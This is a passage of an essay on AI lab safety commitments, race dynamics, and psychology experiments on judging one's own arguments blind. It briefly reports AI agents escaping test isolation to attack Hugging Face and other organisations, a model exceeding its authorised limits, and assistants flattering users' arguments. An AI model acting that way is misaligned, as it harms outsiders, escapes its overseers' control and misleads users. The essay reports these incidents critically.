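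These figures are limited evidence. eWeek points out that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model behaves in use. A company with excellent policies could build a more dangerous system than one with poor policies because it is better at building AI. The institute also isn't neutral about the race, since it organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause. But it judged every company by the same standard, which the companies don't do when they judge themselves.

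According to Axios, the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. In *Core views*, Anthropic said it planned to promise to develop models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards, and it made such a promise later that year. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

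The obvious reason for this change is that a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one. But suppose every company adopted the same rule. At most one can have a significant lead over all the others. When two are level at the front, which is when the race is likely to be most intense, neither has to stop.

Both leading companies also had serious accidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April.

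Both companies then accepted some delay. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

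Delays like these are better evidence than a founding statement because they cost money. They are a reason to trust both companies more than a company that would have carried on. But they don't show which of the two is safer, and both companies acted after their models had already attacked outsiders.

### Excuses that work for rivals too

Critics accuse Anthropic of abandoning its original purpose. They say it led early investors to believe it wouldn't push AI's abilities forward, then released models that did. They also say it quietly weakened its safety policy and used secret agreements to stop departing employees from criticising it.

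Joe Carlsmith answers some of these charges in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He grants there is at least some evidence that early investors got that impression. He thinks that if Anthropic made a commitment and broke it, that was bad and a reason to trust its other commitments less. But Anthropic had made sacrifices to avoid pushing the frontier, which suggests that its reluctance was sincere, even if other considerations later outweighed it. He sees a difference between benefiting from sincere reluctance that didn't last and breaking a promise.

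Carlsmith thinks the secret agreements were wrong. Anthropic stopped using them and said it wouldn't enforce the old ones, though he thinks a co-founder's public explanation was misleading until the co-founder clarified it. He says Anthropic's changes to its safety policy may have been reasonable, but that they show how little anyone can rely on a voluntary policy that a company is free to revise. Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this and had shown the post to its communications staff, though he was speaking only for himself.

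His distinction between no longer being reluctant and breaking a promise is fair, but it applies to rivals too. OpenAI's founders may have been just as sincere about building AI through a nonprofit, and may have changed course because they found they needed far more money than donors would give. Anyone who forgives Anthropic for responding to competition has to forgive OpenAI for it too, unless they can point to a difference in what the two companies promised or how openly each changed its position.

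Promises about who can stop a company have the same weakness. Altman's 2015 plan gave OpenAI's board the power to block dangerous releases. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days, and Fortune later described the episode as a failed mutiny. Anthropic has a trust meant to protect its mission. One reader of Carlsmith's post understood that the trust controlled three of the five board seats as of November 2024, but that a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change it. An applicant who thinks the trust makes Anthropic different should find out whether it could survive the kind of revolt that defeated OpenAI's board.

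### If everyone acts on the argument

So far, each company has asked what would happen if it alone left the race. But if every company decides to race because it expects the others to, they all race, even if all of them would rather stop. Each company is right that the others won't stop, but its own decision to race is part of the reason.

In a footnote, Carlsmith discusses a version of this objection that treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, where each participant does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if they all cooperated. Some theories of rational choice recommend acting on the policy you would want everyone who reasons like you to follow. If the companies reason alike, the others will probably make the same choice as Anthropic. On these theories, Anthropic should stop, because it would want all of them to stop.

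Carlsmith replies that some current and potential competitors profess beliefs and intentions that suggest they would go ahead whatever anyone else did. Their choices aren't suitably correlated with Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't influence them by choosing well. He mentions that some theories might imply that Anthropic should follow the policy these competitors would adopt if they had better views, but he finds that less natural.

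Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if every company races and 5 per cent if they all stop. If one careful company stops and the rest carry on, the risk rises to 25 per cent, because a less careful company is more likely to win. Let *p* be the chance that all the others would stop if the careful company did. The expected risk from stopping is then 5*p* + 25(1 − *p*) per cent, or 25 − 20*p*, so stopping is safer than racing whenever *p* is above a quarter.

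If four competitors each have a 70 per cent chance of stopping and decide independently, *p* is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent, so the careful company should keep going, though only by a narrow margin. If the four reason so similarly that either all stop or none do, *p* is 70 per cent and the careful company should stop. But Carlsmith's point is that if even one of them would race regardless, *p* is zero, and in this example that means the careful company should keep going.

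The example is too strict, though, because it treats a pause by four companies out of five as worthless. If the company that carries on is a year behind, the other four can stop for most of a year before it catches up, and use the time for safety research. They lose some of that time if it copies their work or recruits their staff. An unconditional racer that is far behind is therefore mainly a reason to limit how long the pause lasts, while one at the front is a reason not to pause.

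Even if some companies will race whatever happens, it doesn't follow that every careful company should join them. Suppose there are two such companies, and the risk with only those two is 20 per cent. Three careful companies are thinking of joining. Each would add 3 percentage points to the risk by speeding up the race. The first would remove 4 points through its safety work, the second 2 and the third only 1, because much of the useful work would already be done.

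| Careful companies in the race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One | 19% |
| Two | 20% |
| Three | 22% |

It is better for one careful company to join than for none to, but worse if three do. If each estimates its effect as though it were the only careful one, all three will join. They can't influence the two companies that will race regardless, but they may well influence one another, since they share the same fears and use the same argument. Carlsmith's reply doesn't cover their choices. And if each is 70 per cent sure that it is the safest, none of them will volunteer to stay out.

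Outsiders also find it hard to tell who would race regardless. Musk signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, according to Fortune (2023), and launched xAI a few months later. At the launch he asked for regulation and accepted a little delay for the sake of safety, according to xAI's summary, reproduced in *Elon Musk Announces xAI*. He also said he had long resisted working on human-level AI. His reason for starting was that others were going to build it, the same reason Anthropic gives.

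Two years later, Musk sounded more willing to go ahead regardless. Presenting a new model in July 2025, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it weren't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen (Fortune, 2025). A competitor could reasonably count that as evidence for Carlsmith's view. But a competitor who reads only *Core views* and the February 2026 policy change could also conclude that Anthropic would never stop. Companies that would all prefer to stop can each believe the others would race no matter what, because a company that feels forced to race acts much like one that would race anyway.

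In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate on how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman agreed that the companies needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

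Letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping, and writing a post is no sacrifice, so this doesn't show that the companies would pause together. But Altman's promise shows that one company's choice can affect another's, at least when the step is small. A stronger test would be whether a company will publicly promise to stop on stated conditions, name the competitors that would have to stop too, and explain how outsiders would check. A company that prefers a joint pause loses little by making that promise, since it can carry on if the others refuse. A company that declined to make it would have to explain whether it distrusted the checks or would race regardless.

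## Can people apply the test to themselves?

An AI researcher can compare the statements of rival companies as an outsider. But when she tests the argument for her own job, she knows it is hers and has to pretend that somebody else made it, which is an imagined swap. In a blind swap, the judge doesn't know whose argument it is. Psychologists have tried versions of both, and in the blind ones many people rejected their own arguments.

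### Rejecting one's own argument

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) gave online participants five short logic puzzles, each with one premise left unstated. In a puzzle of this kind, a shop might sell apples, none of them organic, and the solver has to work out what follows about the shop's fruit. The unstated premise is that apples are fruit, and the valid answer is that some of the fruit isn't organic. Participants chose one of five answers to each puzzle and explained their choice.

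Straight afterwards they saw each puzzle again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and explanation, supposedly from another participant. They could then change their minds. Four of the reminders were accurate, but for one puzzle the researchers switched the labels. Someone who had answered that nothing follows about the fruit would now read that she had given the valid answer. Her real answer, with the explanation she had written a few minutes earlier, was presented as another participant's. If she stuck with the answer she had supposedly given, the researchers counted her as rejecting her own argument.

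| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 174 |
| Said they had noticed the switch | 53% | 46% |
| Rejected their own argument (non-noticers only) | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer was invalid | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer was valid | 41% | 43% |

The people who didn't notice were more critical of bad arguments than of good ones, and their answers improved. In the first experiment, the share of them who answered the switched puzzle validly rose from 41 to 62 per cent.

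Participants might have improved only because they were seeing the puzzle twice. To check this, the researchers added a stage to the second experiment. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer while writing. Writing the argument barely helped. 141 people kept their intuitive answer and 23 changed it, and they were about as likely to abandon a valid answer as an invalid one. They became more discerning only when the same argument seemed to come from somebody else. An AI researcher who writes out her reasons for taking a job therefore shouldn't expect the writing to expose flaws in them.

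### The people who noticed

Around half of the participants said they had noticed the switch. Trouche and colleagues left them out of the main results because people who knew the argument was their own weren't judging it blind.

To identify participants who had spotted the trick, the researchers described it at the end and asked whether they had noticed it. This probably excluded too many people, since only 32 per cent of those who said yes in the first experiment, and 40 per cent in the second, could say which puzzle had changed. Some participants might have kept quiet for fear of losing their pay, so in the second experiment the researchers assured half the participants that they would be paid whatever they said, but this made little difference.

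Leaving out the noticers could still distort the result, because people who had solved the puzzle were more likely to notice. In the first experiment, 64 per cent of them did, compared with 41 per cent of those who had got it wrong. The remaining group therefore had a larger share of bad arguments to reject than the full sample, in which about 53 per cent had answered validly. Non-noticers rejected 41 per cent of their own arguments for valid answers and 66 per cent of those for invalid ones. If the noticers would have done the same, the overall rejection rate would have been about 53 per cent instead of 56. The correction is small, but nobody knows whether that assumption is right.

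The participants who noticed the swap are a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to run a blind swap on herself. Participants were paid 70 cents for ten minutes' work, and many still recognised their own explanation of a logic puzzle. A researcher who has spent months deciding whether to join an AI company would recognise her own reasons at once.

### Loyalty to a label

The rejections have another possible explanation. A participant who rejected her real argument was also keeping an answer she believed was hers. She may have done so because the answer was labeled as hers, rather than because she had examined the argument critically.

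The same team tested this kind of loyalty in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018). In four experiments, with 99, 100, 50 and 50 participants, people estimated life expectancy in eight countries. They then saw each estimate beside another person's, with no arguments for either, and could revise their own.

In the second experiment, the researchers switched the estimates for Japan and Russia. Someone who had guessed 80 years for Japan and 68 for Russia would read that she had guessed 68 for Japan and that another person had guessed 80. If she had thought about Japan again, she should have preferred 80. But people who missed the switch moved on average only 26 per cent of the way towards the supposed stranger's number, giving a final answer of about 71 in this example. In the other three experiments they moved between 22 and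 39 per cent of the way. They favoured whichever estimate they believed was their own, even when the researchers asked them to answer as quickly as possible.

Loyalty to a label could therefore account for some of the rejections in the logic puzzles, but it doesn't easily explain why people rejected more invalid arguments than valid ones. When their real answer was invalid, though, the answer with their name on it was always the valid one, so some of them may just have recognised it as right. The figures of 56 and 58 per cent probably overstate how much stricter people become with a stranger's argument.

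Trouche and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Harvey and Harries in which participants combined forecasts from four advisers. One forecast was either the participant's own earlier forecast or someone else's, and the researchers labelled it as one or the other, sometimes falsely. Participants gave it less weight only when it was someone else's and was labelled that way, so they still favoured their own forecast when it was labelled as someone else's. An AI researcher who imagines a cigarette chemist making her argument still recognises the reasoning as her own, so she may go on favouring it.

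Repetition may add to the effect, since people tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true when they have come across it before. An engineer who hears her company's case for itself every week may be hearing the chemist's version for the first time.

### Trusted and distrusted speakers

Mercier and Sperber have written a book arguing that people reason mainly to persuade and to justify themselves to others. In *Replies to Critics* (2019), they argue that a speaker's standing affects how hard we try to understand an argument, but not what we conclude after a given amount of effort. A competent audience, on this view, should find a mathematical proof just as convincing from a scoundrel as from a very honest person. They report giving people equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources, and the source didn't seem to affect how people evaluated the arguments.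 If people did judge arguments by their speakers, an industry swap would mostly measure what they think of cigarette companies.

The paper they cite, *Objective Evaluation of Demonstrative Arguments* (Trouche, Shao and Mercier, 2019), reports slightly more mixed results from four experiments on arguments whose conclusions follow with certainty from their premises, as in a proof. Participants' confidence in their own answer did not affect how they judged an argument against it, but their trust in the argument's source sometimes did. Their response times and their later answers to similar problems suggested that trust changed how many times they considered the argument, rather than the standard they applied.

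A listener who rejects the chemist's argument may therefore have stopped paying attention too soon. She can avoid this by restating each of his premises in her own words before she decides, as she presumably did with the AI researcher's premises.

The safer-from-inside argument relies partly on forecasts, however, so it isn't a proof. Trouche, Shao and Mercier suggest that people might judge looser arguments like this one objectively too, but their experiments didn't test this.

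Herne, Sipinen and colleagues tested looser arguments in *The Force of the Argument Source* (2022), with a representative sample of adults and a group of students. Participants rated political arguments attributed to someone who would gain from the proposal, someone who would lose from it, someone with no stake, or nobody at all. The source affected ratings of some arguments, but not all. Overall, participants rated arguments from speakers with no stake above those from speakers who would lose, but not above those from speakers who would gain.

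Participants found speakers who argued against their own interests especially hard to believe, perhaps because they suspected a hidden motive. This is surprising, because such speakers have no selfish reason to say what they say. An AI employee who says publicly that her own job does harm may get the same reaction.

### Does it help to ask people to swap?

Many people need a reminder like Galef's selective skeptic test. In *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, participants read one study that found violent video games had an effect and one that found none. People who already believed in the effect rated the quality of the study that found it at 4.71 on average, and the other study at 3.21. Sceptics rated the study that found no effect higher, by 4.15 to 3.36.

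Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tried a remedy very close to Galef's test. In one of their two experiments, people with firm views on the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. The researchers told some of them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. The question reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness. The other experiment, on impressions of people's personalities, had a similar result.

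An AI researcher will probably learn more from asking "What would I make of this story if a tobacco company told it?" than from resolving to be objective. But a less biased verdict isn't necessarily more accurate. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review, gives two ways considering the opposite might work. People may split the difference between the two possibilities, or they may feel less certain and settle on a middling answer. Either would help someone who was too confident, but would also make someone who was right, and had good reason to be sure, less sure than she should be.

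Similar prompts have had uneven effects elsewhere. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people rated a supplier after seeing strong past performance. Considering the opposite lowered their average rating on cost from 6.21 to 5.75 and made them slightly less likely to use the supplier again, but hardly changed their ratings of its service. *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* reports that training helped people working alone test their guesses about a hidden rule. It also cites an experiment in which a simple prompt to think in opposites helped small groups but not individuals.

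### Exposing a double standard

Emile Bruneau and his colleagues confronted people with an inconsistency in their moral judgements. Many people blame Muslims in general when a Muslim extremist commits murder, but don't blame Christians in general when a Christian does. In a survey reported in *Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims* (Bruneau, Kteily and Falk, 2018), 193 non-Muslim Americans rated how responsible Muslims in general were for the 2015 Paris attacks. The average rating was 36 on a scale from 0 to 100.

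The researchers then compared eight videos that they thought might reduce this blame. Many had no effect, but one that pointed out the double standard did reduce it. Since a video contains more than its main point, they also designed an interactive exercise that used questions to bring out the same inconsistency. The exercise reduced blame more than the video had, and also reduced hostility towards Muslims.

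In *A collective blame hypocrisy intervention enduringly reduces hostility towards Muslims* (2020), Bruneau, Kteily and Urbiola repeated the exercise in Spain in a preregistered study. The effect was still there a month and a year later, and they replicated the benefits in another study. The exercise worked best on people who valued consistency in themselves and others.

This is encouraging evidence that imagined swaps can work, because the participants knew which group they were judging. But they could become consistent by blaming Muslims less, which didn't require them to think worse of themselves or give anything up. An AI researcher can likewise be consistent by excusing the cigarette chemist, and keep her own job. Bruneau and colleagues showed that exposing a double standard can make people more lenient towards others, but they didn't show that it makes people stricter with themselves.

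In an experiment published in 2007, Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno asked participants to divide two tasks, one quick and easy and the other long and tedious, between themselves and a stranger. Participants could let chance decide, but most took the easy task. They rated their choice as fairer than other participants did after watching somebody else do the same thing. In a follow-up the next year, the difference disappeared when participants had to remember a string of digits while judging. Valdesolo and DeSteno concluded that people at first feel that they acted unfairly, then use reasoning to justify it.

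If that is right, it supports the symmetry test's rule of recording the verdict first. But speed alone doesn't make people fair. Participants in the life-expectancy experiments still favoured the estimates labelled as theirs when they were hurrying.

The 2007 experiment also found that people extended this leniency to members of their own group, even one the researchers had created a few minutes earlier. Robertson and colleagues' 2024 experiments repeated that part with much larger samples and found the same general leniency, but didn't reproduce the original pattern.

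### From logic puzzles to careers

The most direct evidence that people reject their own arguments when they think someone else made them comes from blind swaps in logic puzzles. A researcher deciding about a job has to imagine the swap, and her decision affects her income, her friendships and her opinion of herself. The experiments may understate how hard this is for her, because the participants had no comparable personal stake in the answers to the puzzles.

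The puzzles also had right answers, so Trouche and colleagues could tell that their participants had become more discerning and not just harsher. Even so, the participants rejected about two in five of their own valid arguments. If a reader rejects an argument about a career, nobody can look up whether she was right.

The puzzle results give a rough idea of how much to learn from one rejection. Suppose a researcher thinks her argument is equally likely to be good or bad, and a reader rejects bad arguments 66 per cent of the time and good ones 41 per cent of the time. After the reader rejects it, the chance that it is bad should rise from 50 to about 62 per cent:

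0.66 ÷ (0.66 + 0.41) = 0.62

If three such readers judge it independently and all reject it, the chance rises to about 81 per cent:

0.66³ ÷ (0.66³ + 0.41³) = 0.81

Readers of career arguments may do better or worse than this, but the calculation shows why she should ask several people and why they shouldn't discuss it before answering.

### Letting other people judge

Since she can't forget which argument is hers, she can give it to people who never knew. A workable version has six steps:

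1. She writes down her argument with the facts it relies on, such as how many companies make the product and what she would have the authority to stop.
2. Somebody else checks the facts and rewrites the text without the names, the job titles or her usual turns of phrase.
3. Several readers who don't know her receive the text.
4. Each reader decides privately whether the argument justifies taking the job, and names the weakest premise.
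5. Each reader then guesses which product and which company the text is about.
6. She sees all the verdicts, including those she dislikes.

The rewriting is the hardest part. For a rival swap, it may be enough to remove the company's name and anything that gives it away. For an industry swap, the editor also has to hide the product, and a product that might cure most diseases or kill everyone is obviously AI. If she removes the benefits and the size of the danger, she may also remove a relevant difference between AI and cigarettes. She should keep such facts but state them in general terms, even if some readers then guess the answer. Their guesses show how blind the test was, as did the answers to the question that Trouche and colleagues asked at the end of their experiments.

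Where the product can't be hidden, the editor can name one product to some readers and a different one to the rest. Ernst and his colleagues used a design that would suit this in *Are reviewers biased against unconventional therapies?* They sent each of 398 journal reviewers one of two versions of a short report on treating obesity, identical except that one concerned an orthodox treatment and the other an unconventional one. Similarly, half of the readers could get the safer-from-inside argument from an AI researcher and the other half from a cigarette chemist. Since no reader would see both versions, none could adjust one verdict to match the other.

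This design needs more than a few readers, because a small group can show a large difference by chance. Suppose ten people take part, five for each version, and four accept the argument from the AI researcher but only one accepts it from the chemist. If those five would have accepted the argument from anybody, chance alone would put at least four of them in the AI group about 10 per cent of the time. With twenty readers and a split of eight to two, the figure is about 1 per cent.

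It matters who the readers are. Trouche and colleagues mention a finding by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel that people weigh others' opinions with much less bias when they haven't already formed their own. Colleagues who have taken similar jobs formed their opinions long ago. They may also be reluctant to say what they think. Mercier and Sperber point out that an employee may go along with her boss's bad reasons without finding them convincing. Strangers who answer privately have less reason to be polite.

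But strangers know less about the industry. A stranger who doesn't know how many careful people applied might accept the claim that a careless person would otherwise take the job. The editor can supply some of this information, and the readers can say which further facts would change their minds.

Knowing which premise readers find weakest is useful because people don't always learn from hearing that they are wrong. Mercier and Sperber discuss an experiment in which seeing the correct solution to a simple accounting problem didn't change the minds of people who had made a mistake, but an explanation that addressed the source of their error did. A researcher who hears that six of her eight readers said no may decide that they don't understand AI. If she learns that five of the six doubt she could ever stop a release, she can find out whether anyone in that job has ever stopped one.

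### Using an AI model as a reader

An AI model is a tempting substitute for a panel of strangers because it can process the same argument under twenty different names in a few minutes. Using a separate conversation for each version also keeps the other versions out of the model's context.

But a model's verdict can also depend on the stated author. In 2025 Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale had four models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, rate how far they agreed with 4,800 short texts on social, political and health topics. The models gave very similar ratings when no author was stated. When the researchers attributed the same texts to a Chinese person, agreement fell in all four models, most of all in DeepSeek's, which is Chinese. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that AI assistants were more positive about an argument when the user said she liked it.

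Newer models may behave differently, so the researcher should check the one she plans to use. She can submit her argument several times with no author named, then as a rival's, then as a cigarette chemist's, and compare the verdicts. She shouldn't mention that she wrote it or hopes it is sound. If the verdict changes with the name, she can use the unattributed version, although the model may still work out that the text is about AI. If she is thinking of joining an AI company, she shouldn't rely on that company's model, because her prospective employer trained it.
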